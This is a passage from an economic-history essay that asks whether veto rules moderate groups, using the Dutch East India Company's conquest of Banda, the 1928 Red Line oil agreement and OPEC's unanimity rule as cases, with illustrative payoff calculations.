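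The board decided all the company's business by a majority of its seventeen members and had no unanimity rule. This reading follows the Dutch text, which the Nationaal Archief has transcribed. Reynders and Gerritsen's translation instead attaches the words "by a majority of votes" to the choice of the seventeenth member. Under majority rule, Amsterdam, with eight votes, needed one vote from another chamber, while its opponents needed all nine of the remaining votes. This helps explain why, according to the encyclopedia entry *Heeren XVII*, the other chambers could outvote Amsterdam in theory but Amsterdam usually got its way.

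One clause came closer to a veto. If the directors couldn't agree on an important matter, or were reluctant to outvote one another, they had to leave the decision to the States General. A chamber that held out could hope to take the decision away from the majority, but it couldn't guarantee that the company would do nothing, and the States General had created the company partly to wage war. The VOC is therefore a test of whether divided control moderates a group. Testing the effect of a veto requires partners who each held one, such as the oil companies that signed the Red Line Agreement of 1928.

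### What divided the chambers and what united them

The charter's detailed rules suggest what the chambers expected to quarrel about. Ships had to return to the harbour they had left, and if a storm drove one into another chamber's port, the home chamber kept control of the cargo. A chamber with spices in stock had to supply chambers that had none. Each chamber had to send the others its accounts for every fleet, and if a director lost money entrusted to him, his own chamber bore the loss. Even with these rules, the company struggled for its first twenty years with the drawbacks of spreading its operations over six chambers, according to *Schipperen op de Aziatische vaart*, a study of the Enkhuizen chamber by Schalk, Gelderblom and Jonker.

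Dividends and the general accounts caused a different dispute, mainly between directors and investors. Investors had been promised a payment as soon as 5% of a returning cargo was turned into cash, and the right to withdraw their capital after a public audit in the tenth year. The directors kept neither promise. They wanted a lasting business with money for ships and forts, and the States General backed them.

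All the chambers, however, gained from the monopoly. With a single Dutch buyer in Asia and a single Dutch seller at home, they no longer undercut one another, and if the company could also shut out the English, the Portuguese and Asian traders, it could set prices for growers as well. The fixed shares made this common interest stronger. Suppose a plan brings in G and costs C. If gains and costs are divided in the charter's proportions, chamber *i* receives

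s<sub>i</sub> × (G − C)

where s<sub>i</sub> is 1/2 for Amsterdam, 1/4 for Zeeland and 1/16 for each smaller chamber. Whenever G exceeds C, every chamber gains. These are the payoffs that move together in the earlier model, where adding members with vetoes blocks nothing further. Real interests were less tidy, since chambers could disagree about the risks or about where the ships should go, and a director might have scruples. But a chamber that cared only about its share of the profit would have had no reason to veto a profitable conquest.

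Directors also had a private reason to favour large fleets. The charter entitled them to 1% of the cost of fitting out ships as well as 1% of the proceeds of the return cargoes, so a warship could earn them a commission before it brought home any spices.

### The conquest of Banda

Nutmeg is the seed of a fruit, and mace is the seed's red covering. In the early seventeenth century both grew almost exclusively on the Banda Islands, seven small islands about 2,000 kilometres east of Java. *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands* (van Ittersum, 2016) describes a society of competing village confederations, whose *orangkaya*, aristocrats with wealth from trade, met to settle conflicts and negotiate sales. The islanders exchanged their spices for rice from Java and cloth from India. They had largely given up growing their own food, so an exclusive contract with one buyer put their supplies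 at risk as well as their income.

In 1609 the company began to build a fort on the island of Neira without the permission of the *orangkaya*, who ambushed and killed the Dutch commander and his escort. Over the next twelve years the VOC conquered Neira and Ai and imposed increasingly harsh treaties that obliged much of the population to sell nutmeg only to the company. Many islanders kept selling to English and Asian merchants, especially on Lontor, the largest island, which the VOC did not control.

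The English company was the VOC's main European rival there, and by 1618 the two were at war in the archipelago. In 1619 their governments made them stop fighting and share the spices. Under the treaty, the English would pay a third of the cost of the forts and garrisons and could buy a third of the annual spice crop. The people who grew the spices were not a party to the treaty. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the VOC's governor-general in Asia, disliked the arrangement and obstructed English trade as far as he could without openly breaking it.

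Coen sailed for Banda at the end of 1620 with 39 small sailing vessels and fifteen large ships carrying 1,655 men, the largest force the company had yet assembled. *Spice War* (Mostert, 2023) reconstructs the campaign from Dutch letters and a local chronicle. The leader of Hitu, a state on the nearby island of Ambon that was allied with both sides, came along to mediate. Coen demanded a fort on Lontor, the *orangkaya* refused, and the talks failed.

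After several days of fighting, the company's troops took the south-western half of the island. Most of its communities surrendered, but many people had fled into the mountains and fortified themselves there. Coen used their resistance, and rumours of a plot to kill the Dutch, as grounds to seize 47 *orangkaya*. His men tortured them until they confessed. Three died under interrogation, and the company's Japanese mercenaries executed the other 44. The company deported the people it could catch and cut off the rest through the rainy season. When soldiers entered the mountains, they found that thousands had died of hunger and disease.

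Estimates of the toll vary because they combine different losses. Historians commonly estimate that about 15,000 people lived on the islands before the conquest and about 1,000 remained afterwards. That leaves about 14,000 killed, enslaved or driven out, though popular accounts often say they were all killed. An Indonesian study, *Conquest of the Banda Islands by the Vereenigde Oostindische Compagnie (1609–1621)*, puts the loss at 90 percent of the indigenous population.

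Mostert's evidence on refugees shows that fewer than 14,000 people died. In September 1624 a Venetian resident of Batavia, the company's headquarters on Java, reported that about 500 Bandanese were living in the port of Makassar, and a Dutch governor wrote that ships from Makassar had recently picked up another thousand. Those 1,500 people alone exceed the 1,000 survivors implied by the usual figure, and others had escaped elsewhere.

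The size of Banda's population before the conquest is uncertain too. The historian Marjolein van Pagee had accepted that Coen's forces murdered about 14,000 people. In Histori Bersama's *Preface of the Indonesian translation of Banda*, she explains that three descendants of the islanders, who knew their family trees by heart, changed her mind by telling her that their ancestors had moved to other islands before 1621. If many families had done so, fewer people were on Banda when Coen landed, and the estimates of both the population and the death toll are too high. Van Pagee still calls the conquest a genocide, because the company killed thousands and removed the Bandanese from their islands as a people.

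The company then brought in free settlers, known as *perkeniers*, to run nutmeg plantations with slave labour. According to *Colonisation and Cultivation* (2026), growers largely kept the old methods, and productivity stagnated or fell after the conquest, contrary to the common view that the Dutch made production more efficient. If so, the company gained mainly by controlling who could buy nutmeg and at what price, rather than by producing more of it.

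### Officers who objected

The best-documented opposition to the company's methods came from senior officers in Asia. Steven van der Hagen already opposed a strict monopoly when he became governor of Ambon in 1617. Ambon and its neighbours grew cloves, and the directors wanted to keep out the junks (Asian trading ships) that came to buy them. In May 1617 van der Hagen wrote to the directors that the inhabitants couldn't do without the junks, which brought rice, salt and other necessities, and that the people of Hoamoal, the peninsula north of Ambon, would ten times sooner be rid of the Dutch.

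He carried out his orders all the same and sent a ship to hunt for junks. Local people warned a Dutch merchant that if the company boarded any, they would burn down its lodges. Van der Hagen then pointed out that the company's treaty with the sultan of Ternate, its chief ally in the region, covered only cloves, and that a Dutch admiral had promised not to harm Muslims who traded in other goods. In his letters he therefore discussed the islanders as well as the danger to the company.

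Laurens Reael, Coen's predecessor as governor-general, reasoned mostly from the company's interests. He thought too strict a monopoly would antagonise the sultan and weaken the sultan's hold over his governors. He also doubted that the company had the right, or the military strength, to exclude its European competitors. But Reael also wanted a monopoly, and Mostert reports van Ittersum's argument that Reael and Coen had very similar ideas about what to do in Banda.

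Artus Gijsels, second-in-command on Ambon until 1620, made the sharpest criticism. He calculated that the company charged 50 or 60 reals for a load of rice that foreign traders had sold for 20 or less, and that cloth had risen from 10 reals to 30 or 40. The policy might serve the company, he wrote, but that did not make it proper, and "God does not bless such usury." Yet he too called the Bandanese a "heap of scoundrels" and thought the war against them necessary. Historians generally credit him with an anonymous pamphlet that condemned the depopulation of the islands and the execution of their leaders.

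If these three men had held vetoes, they might well have stopped the hunt for junks, and with it much hardship around Ambon. They would probably not have stopped an attack on Banda, since Gijsels and Reael both thought the Bandanese were impossible to work with and a campaign was unavoidable. Some of Coen's critics were appalled at how he carried it out, so a veto over methods might have saved lives. But by the time he sailed, none of the three remained in Asia. The directors had preferred Coen to Reael and accepted Reael's resignation, van der Hagen had lost his post in 1619, and Gijsels had gone home in 1620.

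Officers in Asia could sometimes disobey orders. Frederik de Houtman, the governor in Ternate, ignored Coen's order to demolish forts there because he thought it unwise. Distance gave him something close to a veto, which he used to protect the company's position and that of its ally.

The critics' practical warnings proved right. Most of the local leaders who controlled clove sales to foreign traders stayed away from the assembly that Coen held on Ambon after the conquest, apparently because they feared the same fate as the *orangkaya*. Armed men burned down the company's lodge at Luhu. Fleets from Makassar, some of them with cannon and muskets, bought cloves that the company regarded as its own, and by 1625 the company was getting too few cloves even for its trade within Asia. Its leaders in Batavia responded by authorising more force.

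### The directors' response to Coen

The plan of 1621 was to a large extent the directors' as well as Coen's. They knew what kind of governor they were appointing, because on 1 January 1614 Coen had sent them a long treatise on strategy, which van Goor discusses in *Empires*. Coen argued there that the company would never win a spice monopoly through the cooperation of Asian rulers unless it could also compel them. That same year the directors wrote that the company should consider overrunning the Bandanese, killing the leading inhabitants, driving out the others and settling the islands with imported "heathens".

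When Coen came home in 1623, the Heren XVII were not in session, and he went to the States General first. According to the record of the meeting, which the Dutch magazine De Gids printed in 1933, Coen described his expeditions and his plans for reducing the company's costs, and the assembly thanked him for his services and asked for a written report. He served a second term as governor-general from 1627 until his death in 1629.

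Neither body could claim that no one objected at the time. Van Ittersum cites two accounts from 1622, apparently by high-ranking company servants, that criticise the beheading of the *orangkaya* and the harsh treatment of Bandanese prisoners. In one, the writer warned that the events might damage the company's reputation, because the Dutch had long denounced Spanish cruelty in the Americas in their war propaganda. The provincial assembly of Utrecht received a copy of the other account in November 1622.

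### Investors who wanted a vote

The company's investors had no meeting and no vote, and its directors held office for life. Most investors were therefore outsiders to its decisions by the definition used here, though they were far better placed than the Bandanese. They could sell their shares, publish pamphlets and lobby the government.

Several leading investors left the board in its first years because they disagreed with its direction. One prominent investor, Isaac le Maire, sent the Republic's highest official a long complaint in 1609 and then bet against the company's shares in the hope of forcing a change. Gelderblom and colleagues describe a conflict between commercially minded shareholders and a war party that controlled the board and had direct access to the States General. This gives the moderation argument some support. The company spent money on forts and fleets that it might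 have paid out as dividends, and investors with a veto might have kept it smaller and less warlike. But they would have restrained it only while war looked like a bad investment, and a nutmeg monopoly promised large profits.

The main protest came in 1622 and 1623, when the charter was due for renewal and news of Banda had reached the Netherlands. The protesters held almost 40% of the share capital. According to de Jongh, they complained that the directors had not presented accounts, had dealt with the company on their own behalf, had traded shares on inside information and had paid themselves too much. They demanded a say in the choice of directors and in borrowing, and pointed to the English company, whose members elected directors every year. They also urged merchants not to invest in the new Dutch West India Company. De Jongh does not mention the conduct of the war in Banda among their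 grievances.

As a result of the protest, the charter of 1623 let large investors nominate candidates for director, restricted insider trading, encouraged a yearly dividend and set up a committee of nine shareholders to supervise the directors. The directors frustrated many of these reforms. The Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands, the bibliography of early Dutch printing, lists a 1624 pamphlet titled *Eenighe protesten gedaen teghens het wechnemen der reecken-boecken* ("Some protests made against the removal of the account books").

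Later renewals of the charter gave critics further opportunities, because the company needed political support each time. Towns and provinces bargained for extra directors in one of the chambers, and in wartime the States General sometimes asked for money or naval help. Gaastra writes that the company's methods in Asia entered these discussions only late in the eighteenth century, and that even then nobody pressed any real criticism.

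## The Red Line Agreement of 1928

In 1928 the partners in the Iraq Petroleum Company signed a contract that none of them could change without the consent of the rest, whereas the board of the Dutch East India Company could outvote any of its chambers. The contract covered most of the Middle East and probably helped keep much of the region's oil underground.

### Five partners with unequal supplies

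Calouste Gulbenkian, an Ottoman-Armenian businessman, founded the company, called the Turkish Petroleum Company until 1929, in 1912 to bring rival oil firms into one venture. The historian Conlin (2018) writes in *From the Jaws of Defeat* that Gulbenkian wanted to prevent it from serving one nation's foreign policy or being controlled by any single partner. His design resembles the moderation argument, since he expected rivals inside one company to check one another.

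In June 1914 the Ottoman grand vizier promised the company the oil of Mosul and Baghdad, two provinces that later became part of Iraq. Britain seized Deutsche Bank's quarter share during the First World War and agreed at the San Remo conference in 1920 to transfer it to France. The French government created the Compagnie Française des Pétroles (CFP) in 1924 to hold the share. American oil companies complained that Britain and France were shutting them out, and the State Department demanded an "open door" for firms of every nation. According to *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, part of a US Senate subcommittee's report on the oil companies, the Department knew that only American firms could then take advantage of this policy.

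The partners signed on 31 July 1928, and their positions were as follows:

| Partner | Share | Oil elsewhere | Interest in Iraqi oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Persian (now BP) | 23.75% | Iran | Hold it in reserve |
| Royal Dutch Shell | 23.75% | The Americas, Dutch East Indies | Hold it in reserve |
| American group | 23.75% | United States, Venezuela | Gain entry, then hold it in reserve |
| CFP | 23.75% | None | Produce it quickly |
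| Calouste Gulbenkian | 5% | None | Keep the partners bound together |

By 1934 only two firms remained in the American group, Standard Oil of New Jersey ("Jersey Standard") and Standard Oil of New York ("Socony"), which later merged to become ExxonMobil. Jersey Standard, Shell and Anglo-Persian had more oil than they could sell at the prices they wanted. Two months after the Red Line Agreement, they signed an agreement at Achnacarry in Scotland to restrict supply around the world. Conlin describes Iraq as their swing producer, a source whose output the owners raise or lower to suit the market. France had no oil of its own and depended on American supplies, so CFP wanted wells and pipelines as soon as possible. But it lacked the money and technical skill to explore the Middle East without its partners, who were less dependent on it.

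### How the clause worked

The self-denying clause that bound the partners was older than the red line. In an agreement of 19 March 1914, they committed not to produce oil in the area "otherwise than through the Turkish Petroleum Company" (copy in the Qatar Digital Library, *File 3877/1912 Pt 5*). The British and German governments, two banks and two oil groups signed it, but nobody signed for the Ottoman Empire, whose land it concerned.

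In the 1920s Gulbenkian insisted on keeping the clause. The encyclopedia entry *Red Line Agreement* reports that the French supported him and the other partners did not. It also recounts a legend that Gulbenkian drew the border with a red pencil because nobody was sure where the Ottoman Empire had ended. The line enclosed nearly all of the Middle East except Iran and Kuwait. Gulbenkian later wrote, "Never was the open door so hermetically sealed."

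A partner that learned of a promising site in Arabia could not drill there on its own without breaking the contract. It could propose that the joint company drill, but partners that already had too much oil had little reason to agree. Or it could ask all of them to release it from the clause. The partnership was formed to develop Iraq's oil, but the clause let each partner stop the others from acting alone across the region. It gave no partner the power to make the company produce more.

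Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company could raise its output by 100 barrels, which the partners would divide according to their shares, and that each barrel would earn its owner 1. The extra oil would also lower prices, which would cost each of the three large groups 30 on what it sells from other fields. Each of them would receive 23.75 and end up 6.25 worse off. CFP and Gulbenkian, who have no other oil, would gain 28.75 between them, so they could compensate the other three for their total loss of 18.75 and keep 10. If lower prices cost each large group 35 instead, the five partners together would lose 5, and no side payment among them could make the plan acceptable to all five. If Iraq would have earned 20 in royalties, the plan would still fail, even though the partners and Iraq together would have gained 15. Iraq would miss out on the royalties and buyers on the lower prices.

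A vetoed plan leaves outsiders at the default outcome, which does them little harm if they can turn to someone else. Iraq could not, because the company had a virtual monopoly on its oil from 1925 to 1961, so the fields stayed idle unless the partners chose to work them.

### How Iraq lost its share

At San Remo, Britain and France had promised Iraq 20% of the company. *‘Fouled by Oil’?* (Conlin, 2024) follows that promise through the Lausanne peace conference of 1922–23, where Turkey claimed Mosul. Britain then governed Iraq under a League of Nations mandate. The British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, proposed giving Iraq's 20% to Turkey to make up for the loss of Mosul. Ja'far Pasha, the Iraqi defence minister and the country's unofficial representative at Lausanne, answered that his government would accept the loss of its share if this secured the frontier. Sir Percy Cox, the British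 High Commissioner in Baghdad, thought it would be "suicidal" for Iraq to give away any oil assets. Cox wanted a company to develop the oil on the state's behalf, instead of owning the concession and paying Iraq a royalty.

In December 1922, however, Anglo-Persian, which held half of the Turkish Petroleum Company, agreed to Shell's proposal that the two of them, the French and the Americans should hold equal shares. Anglo-Persian would receive a royalty on production in return for its smaller stake, a side payment between members. Philip Lloyd-Greame, the president of the Board of Trade, told Shell that peace in the East could not wait for the companies' convenience. Shell refused to give way, and officials in London expected the companies to call the government's bluff. Italy and Turkey also failed to get shares. The existing partners could refuse to have their shares cut, while Iraq depended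 on British officials who had already offered its share to someone else.

Iraq tried again in 1946, when its economics minister asked the company to honour old promises of a 10% stake. Gulbenkian feared that Iraq would otherwise nationalise the company, so he proposed moving 10% of the shares to an Iraqi holding company, which could sell them to the public. The company's managing director, John Skliros, agreed, but none of the other partners did. CFP, the partner most dependent on Iraqi oil, refused to consider the idea. Conlin attributes the refusal to French officials' contempt for Arab leaders. By then Iraq had obtained the right to nominate one director of a subsidiary, Basrah Petroleum. In 1972 Iraq nationalised the company's operations.

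### How much oil stayed in the ground

In 1943 Iraq produced 25.3 million barrels, while Iran, where Anglo-Persian had no partners, produced 75.3 million. The Senate report also gives figures for Jersey Standard in 1946, when the company received an average of 9,300 barrels a day from Iraq and its Venezuelan subsidiary produced 450,000. If 9,300 was exactly Jersey Standard's 11.875% share, the Iraq Petroleum Company's entire output was about 78,000 barrels a day, roughly a sixth of the Venezuelan subsidiary's.

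Time's *Oil Agreement*, a contemporary article on the 1944 oil pact between the United States and Britain, reported that the Red Line Agreement had slowed drilling in parts of the Middle East. The historian Fitzgerald (1991), in *Compagnie Française des Pétroles and the Defense of the Red Line Regime*, concludes that the large companies valued the agreement as a safe way to keep much of the region's oil in the ground, because extra supply might have started a price war in Asia.

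The war explains part of the gap between Iraq and Iran. After Italy joined the fighting in 1940, the company could no longer ship crude out of the Mediterranean, and the other partners sold what a small refinery at Haifa could process. Saudi Arabia, where the owners had not signed the agreement, produced only 4.9 million barrels in 1943. Transport had also limited Iraqi oil before the war, since there was no pipeline to the Mediterranean until 1935. CFP's share of the construction cost had passed £2.5 million by the end of 1934.

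The depression made companies less interested in new fields even where the clause did not apply. Gulbenkian and the Franco-Belgian firm Pétrofina had planned a syndicate for northern Iran, outside the line, but they shelved it because of the slump and the difficulty of getting the oil out. CFP did not always want more oil either. In 1935 its president, Ernest Mercier, said that more crude would be "disastrous" because the company could neither refine nor distribute it.

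By the end of the war these explanations were weaker. Skliros remarked in December 1944 that only CFP seemed interested in raising production. Higher output required new pipelines, which the other large groups were in no hurry to build, so the lack of a pipeline was partly their own choice. Some of the later delay had other causes. The United States controlled exports of steel pipe, and in October 1947 a senator objected to sending any to Iraq. Strikes in Iraq, caused partly by frustration at the slow development of the oilfields, gave Socony a reason for further delay.

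American experts estimated in 1944 that the Middle East could produce up to four times as much oil as it could sell over the next ten to fifteen years. Some fields would therefore have stood idle under any contract, and joint ownership gave the partners a reason to leave Iraq's idle. In a June 1946 memorandum, Ronald Stoner, a director of the rival Standard Oil of California (Socal), argued that Jersey Standard could never get ahead of Shell because the more oil it developed in their joint ventures, the more Shell received. Anglo-Persian likewise kept all the oil it produced in Iran, while more than three quarters of Iraq's went to its competitors.

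### The French refusal of 1934

A veto can also protect outsiders by blocking a plan that would hurt them, and CFP's veto may have done so once. Socal had never signed the agreement, so it was free to drill inside the line. It struck oil on Bahrain in 1932 and the next year beat the Iraq Petroleum Company to a concession in eastern Saudi Arabia. Jersey Standard, Socony and Shell feared that Socal would cut prices in Asia to find customers, and they wanted to buy it out. In 1934 they asked CFP to let them move the line so that Bahrain and Socal's Saudi concession lay outside it, which would have let them make a deal without sharing it.

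CFP sold nothing in Asia and had no reason to fear a price war there. It refused to change the line, and it let the American firms negotiate only if they would offer every partner its share. The first round of talks failed, and Jersey Standard blamed the restrictions. In 1935 the large companies offered CFP a lower price for its Iraqi crude. Mercier accepted the trade, partly because CFP could not afford its share of Socal's concessions, and the French prime minister approved it after Mercier threatened to resign. By November the talks with Socal had stalled again. In 1936 Socal went into partnership with the Texas Company (Texaco), which had customers in Asia.

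If CFP had agreed in 1934, the cartel might have bought its main competitor in the Gulf, at the expense of Asian customers and perhaps of Saudi Arabia. But Fitzgerald cannot say exactly why the second round failed, and the partnership with Texaco appealed to Socal because it let the company remain a producer. CFP was protecting its legal rights, and it gave up its objection once the price was good enough.

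### The break over Saudi Arabia

After World War II, Aramco, Socal and Texaco's venture in Saudi Arabia, could produce oil for 33 cents a barrel and sell it for as little as 90 cents, while the older companies charged $1.30 or more. Jersey Standard and Socony wanted a share of the oil and some relief from the competition. They offered customers and capital, and together sought 40% of Aramco. The self-denying clause would have split that stake among the members of the Iraq Petroleum Company, giving each of the four large groups 9.5% of Aramco and Gulbenkian 2%.

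In September 1946 the two American firms told their partners that the agreement was void and that honouring it might expose them to prosecution under US antitrust law. Conlin thinks the fear was partly genuine, although State Department officials knew that it was also a convenient excuse. Anglo-Persian at first said the agreement still stood, but changed its position after taking legal advice. On 20 December it signed a contract to sell the two firms 133 million tons of oil over twenty years. Six days later Jersey Standard announced that it would take 30% of Aramco and Socony 10%. French diplomats called the sale a payment for British consent, and Conlin also writes that the Americans had bought Anglo-Persian off.

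CFP and Gulbenkian sued in London. Conlin estimates that a full share of the Saudi venture would have cost CFP at least $107 million, at a time when American aid was paying for half of France's crude oil imports. The French official in charge of fuel policy admitted privately that France neither needed the share nor had the capital for it. But a trial would have made the partners' profits public while governments across the region were demanding a larger share of those profits. Orville Harden of Jersey Standard described the French position as "essentially an effort to extort some kind of pay-off under threat of reprisals".

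The partners settled in the early hours of 3 November 1948, eight hours before the court's last extension ran out. The Americans kept their stakes in Aramco without sharing them. Gulbenkian received an extra 250,000 tons of crude a year. CFP won a commitment to a 30-inch pipeline from Iraq by 1952, and the right to take more than its share of the oil if it compensated the others. This resembles the bargain in the invented example, in which CFP and Gulbenkian pay the large groups to accept higher output.

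Several French historians regard the settlement as a defeat for France because CFP stayed out of Saudi Arabia. Conlin disagrees, arguing that without French pressure and Gulbenkian's advice the other partners might have let Iraqi production stagnate. If he is right, CFP and Gulbenkian raised Iraq's royalties while pursuing more oil for themselves. Iraq still had no vote on how much the company produced and did not receive the 10% it had asked for in 1946.

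## OPEC, a cartel whose members each hold a veto

Iraq had no vote in the company that pumped its oil. In September 1960 its government met those of Iran, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela in Baghdad, and the five founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), in which each had a vote. At first, foreign companies still decided how much oil most members produced. Governments took over most of the fields during the 1970s, and since 1982 the members have acted as a cartel, agreeing limits on output to support the price instead of competing. Some members have gone to war with each other, and every member can veto OPEC's decisions, so by the moderation argument OPEC ought to be a mild cartel.

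### The voting rules

OPEC's highest authority is the Conference, where delegations from the member countries meet and each Full Member has one vote. Article 11 of the Statute, in the edition that OPEC (2012) published, requires "the unanimous agreement of all Full Members" for every decision of the Conference except on procedural matters. Members can also change their minds afterwards, because a resolution normally takes effect after 30 days unless members notify the Secretariat in that time that they object. A country that missed the meeting can object too, but its silence counts as consent. Gabon therefore has the same power to stop a resolution as Saudi Arabia, which produces many times more oil.

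Other decisions need less agreement. The Board of Governors, which manages the organisation, decides by simple majority. A new Full Member needs the votes of three quarters of the existing ones, including all the founders, and must have "fundamentally similar interests" to theirs. In the earlier model, a veto restrains a group less when its members' payoffs move together, and the similar-interests requirement favours candidates whose payoffs move with those of existing members.

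Article 2 of the Statute asks members to give due regard to a regular supply of oil for consumers and a fair return for investors, as well as to their own steady income, but these outsiders have no vote. Article 4 guards against attempts to split the members. If oil companies punish one country for carrying out an OPEC decision, the others must refuse any better terms those companies offer to undermine the decision.

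OPEC+ is a separate, larger group in which OPEC's members have coordinated output with Russia, Kazakhstan and other exporters since 2016. It had 21 members by November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). It does not appear to have a published voting rule like Article 11. Its ministers issue joint statements and seem to need something close to consensus, since one country's objections can hold up a decision.

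Smaller groups within OPEC+ also act on their own. From 2023, eight countries, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iraq, made extra "voluntary" cuts that needed only their own consent. This is individual unanimity in Kliemt's sense. Article 11 is closer to collective unanimity, except that oil buyers don't belong to the collective.

### Why rivals want the same price

Iran and Iraq fought each other from 1980 to 1988, and Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, yet all three stayed in OPEC. They sell oil on the same world market, so a higher price gives each more money to spend on its own goals, including on weapons to use against the others.

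Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten members each produce 3 million barrels a day at a cost of $10 a barrel. Other countries produce 70 million, and the price is $60. Every million barrels withdrawn from the market raises the price by $5. The members agree to cut their output by a tenth, to 2.7 million barrels each. Their daily profits then depend on how many of them keep to the agreement:

| Members that cut | Price | Profit of a member that cuts | Profit of a member that doesn't |
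|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60.00 | | $150.0m |
| All ten | $75.00 | $175.5m | |
| Nine | $73.50 | $171.5m | $190.5m |
| Three | $64.50 | $147.2m | $163.5m |

If all ten cut, each earns $25.5 million a day more, so the plan passes without side payments. Buyers pay $15 more for each of the 97 million barrels they still buy and go without the other 3 million. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, they lose about $1,478 million a day. The cartel gains $255 million of this, and producers outside it gain $1,050 million without cutting anything. Nobody gets the remaining $172.5 million, because the missing barrels were worth more to buyers than they cost to produce. In practice, a higher price would encourage other producers to pump more, so the price would rise by less than $15.

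To carry out such a cut, OPEC sets a quota for each member. In the simplest version, the quota is a baseline, the output from which the group counts cuts, multiplied by the same fraction for everyone:

q<sub>i</sub> = b<sub>i</sub> × (1 − c)

Here b<sub>i</sub> is member i's baseline and c is the size of the cut. The members share an interest in a cut that raises their profits, but each also wants a high baseline for itself and gains by secretly producing more than q<sub>i</sub>.

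### What outsiders pay

*(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2019) estimates part of the cost of OPEC's market power. It uses data on almost every known oil field to compare what the industry spent on production with what it would have spent if nothing had distorted the order in which fields came into use. When a cartel holds back cheap oil, more expensive fields replace some of it, and the world pays more to produce the same amount.

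From 1970 to 2014 the extra cost of producing oil came to about $744 billion. Market power accounted for 14.1% to 21.9% of this, or $105 billion to $163 billion, so most of the waste had other causes, according to an earlier version of the work, *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2017). Some outsiders also gained from OPEC's limits on output. Unrestrained production by its members would have substantially reduced the Russian and American shares of the market, according to *Limits on OPEC Output Increase Global Oil Production Costs* (2017), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

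These figures leave out the losses from oil that was never produced. In *The Economic Cost of OPEC's Control of Global Oil*, Asker estimates that including them raises the total economic cost from 1970 to 2014 to $5.7 trillion, which he compares to a global recession lasting two and a half years. About 85% of that total comes from sales that never took place, even though buyers would have paid more for the oil than it cost to supply.

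The larger figure is less certain because it draws partly on work still in progress. The other 15% would be about $855 billion, more than five times the highest published estimate of the production costs due to market power, so the two calculations evidently measure those costs differently. Neither one counts the extra money buyers paid for the oil they did get, since economists treat this as a transfer from buyers to sellers. In the invented example, buyers lose more than eight times the net loss to the world. If the estimate of the net loss is right, buyers therefore probably lost well over $5.7 trillion.

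### Oil that nobody burned

Burning oil releases carbon dioxide, which harms people who neither buy nor sell the oil, and a cartel that holds back oil reduces that harm. In *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2024) estimate that OPEC's market power prevented more than 67 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1970 and 2021, equal to 17.8% of the carbon budget for the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C target. They value the avoided climate damage at $4,073 billion. They credit the general idea to Buchanan, who had earlier drawn the curve of external costs with Tullock. Buchanan observed in a 1969 paper that market power can offset the overproduction of something that harms third parties.

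The saving in emissions is a net effect. NBER's *The Environmental Benefits of OPEC's Collusive Behavior* explains that the cartel also shifts production between its members and from members to other countries. Where the replacement fields are dirtier than those OPEC holds back, the shift cancels part of the saving.

The paper concludes that the environmental benefit outweighs the loss from producing oil in the wrong places. This comparison leaves out the loss from trade that never took place, which makes up most of the $5.7 trillion. The paper's figures imply a value of about $61 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. At about $85 a tonne, the climate benefit would equal the full $5.7 trillion, though the two estimates cover different periods and one is provisional. Whether OPEC has been good or bad for outsiders as a whole therefore depends heavily on how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide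 does.

The gains and losses also fall on different people. A driver in 1980 paid more for petrol, while much of the climate benefit will go to people born later, including many in countries that use little oil. Neither group had a vote in OPEC, and its members would have had the same reason to cut output if doing so had made the climate worse.

### Whether members keep to their quotas

Some scholars doubt that OPEC restricts output at all. The political scientist Jeff Colgan (2013) ran four statistical tests and found no significant correlation between membership and lower oil production once he controlled for other relevant factors. By his count, members exceeded their quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. He concludes that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel and that those who think it is should have to prove it. He allows one exception, the 1973 oil crisis, and makes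 no claim about whether OPEC could restrict supply in principle.

This seems to conflict with a cost of $5.7 trillion, but the two findings can be partly reconciled. The $5.7 trillion estimate depends on a model of the oil market without OPEC's influence. If OPEC's output is lower than in that model, the cause might be a joint agreement, or it might be Saudi Arabia holding back oil by itself, because a producer of that size can move the price alone. In the second case, buyers would still pay more, but the unanimity rule would have little to do with it. Colgan's paper also predates OPEC+, which has more members and covers more of the world's oil. A test can also fail to find an effect because there are too few countries to compare.

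If members broke most of their promises, buyers paid less than the members had agreed they should. But cheating, rather than the veto, protected buyers here. Once the price is high, each member does best by exceeding its quota while the others keep to theirs.

Overproduction has continued under OPEC+. In May 2025 Argus Media, which reports on commodity prices, named Kazakhstan and Iraq as the most notable of the members that had consistently exceeded their targets since the start of 2024. Countries that exceed their targets pledge to compensate by producing less later. In June 2026 ministers again stressed the importance of this mechanism, according to the official statement in the Iranian news service Shana (2026).

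### Dividing the output

The members can all gain from a smaller total, but when they divide a fixed total, one member's gain is another's loss. Suppose that in the example one member expands its fields and the others agree to raise its baseline from 3 million barrels to 4 million. If the group still produces 27 million barrels a day, the price stays at $75. The expanding member's quota rises from 2.7 million to about 3.48 million barrels, and it earns another $51 million a day. Each of the other nine loses about $5.7 million a day, or $51 million in total. Each would have a reason to veto the change unless it expected the expanding member to do something worse, such as cheat or leave. The Statute has no provision for side payments between members.

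Countries that have invested in new fields want quotas that reflect their capacity, while others prefer the existing shares. In 2025 ministers tried to settle this by telling the Secretariat to develop a way to assess each member's maximum sustainable capacity. The assessments would set the baselines for 2027. Argus Media reported that a US consulting firm would assess most countries and a non-US firm would assess Russia and Venezuela. For Iran, which is also under sanctions, the group would use average output from August to October 2026, when war was still disrupting oil exports from the Gulf. Using outside firms doesn't remove the conflict, because every country still gains from a higher assessment of its own capacity.

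### The meeting of 29 November 2026

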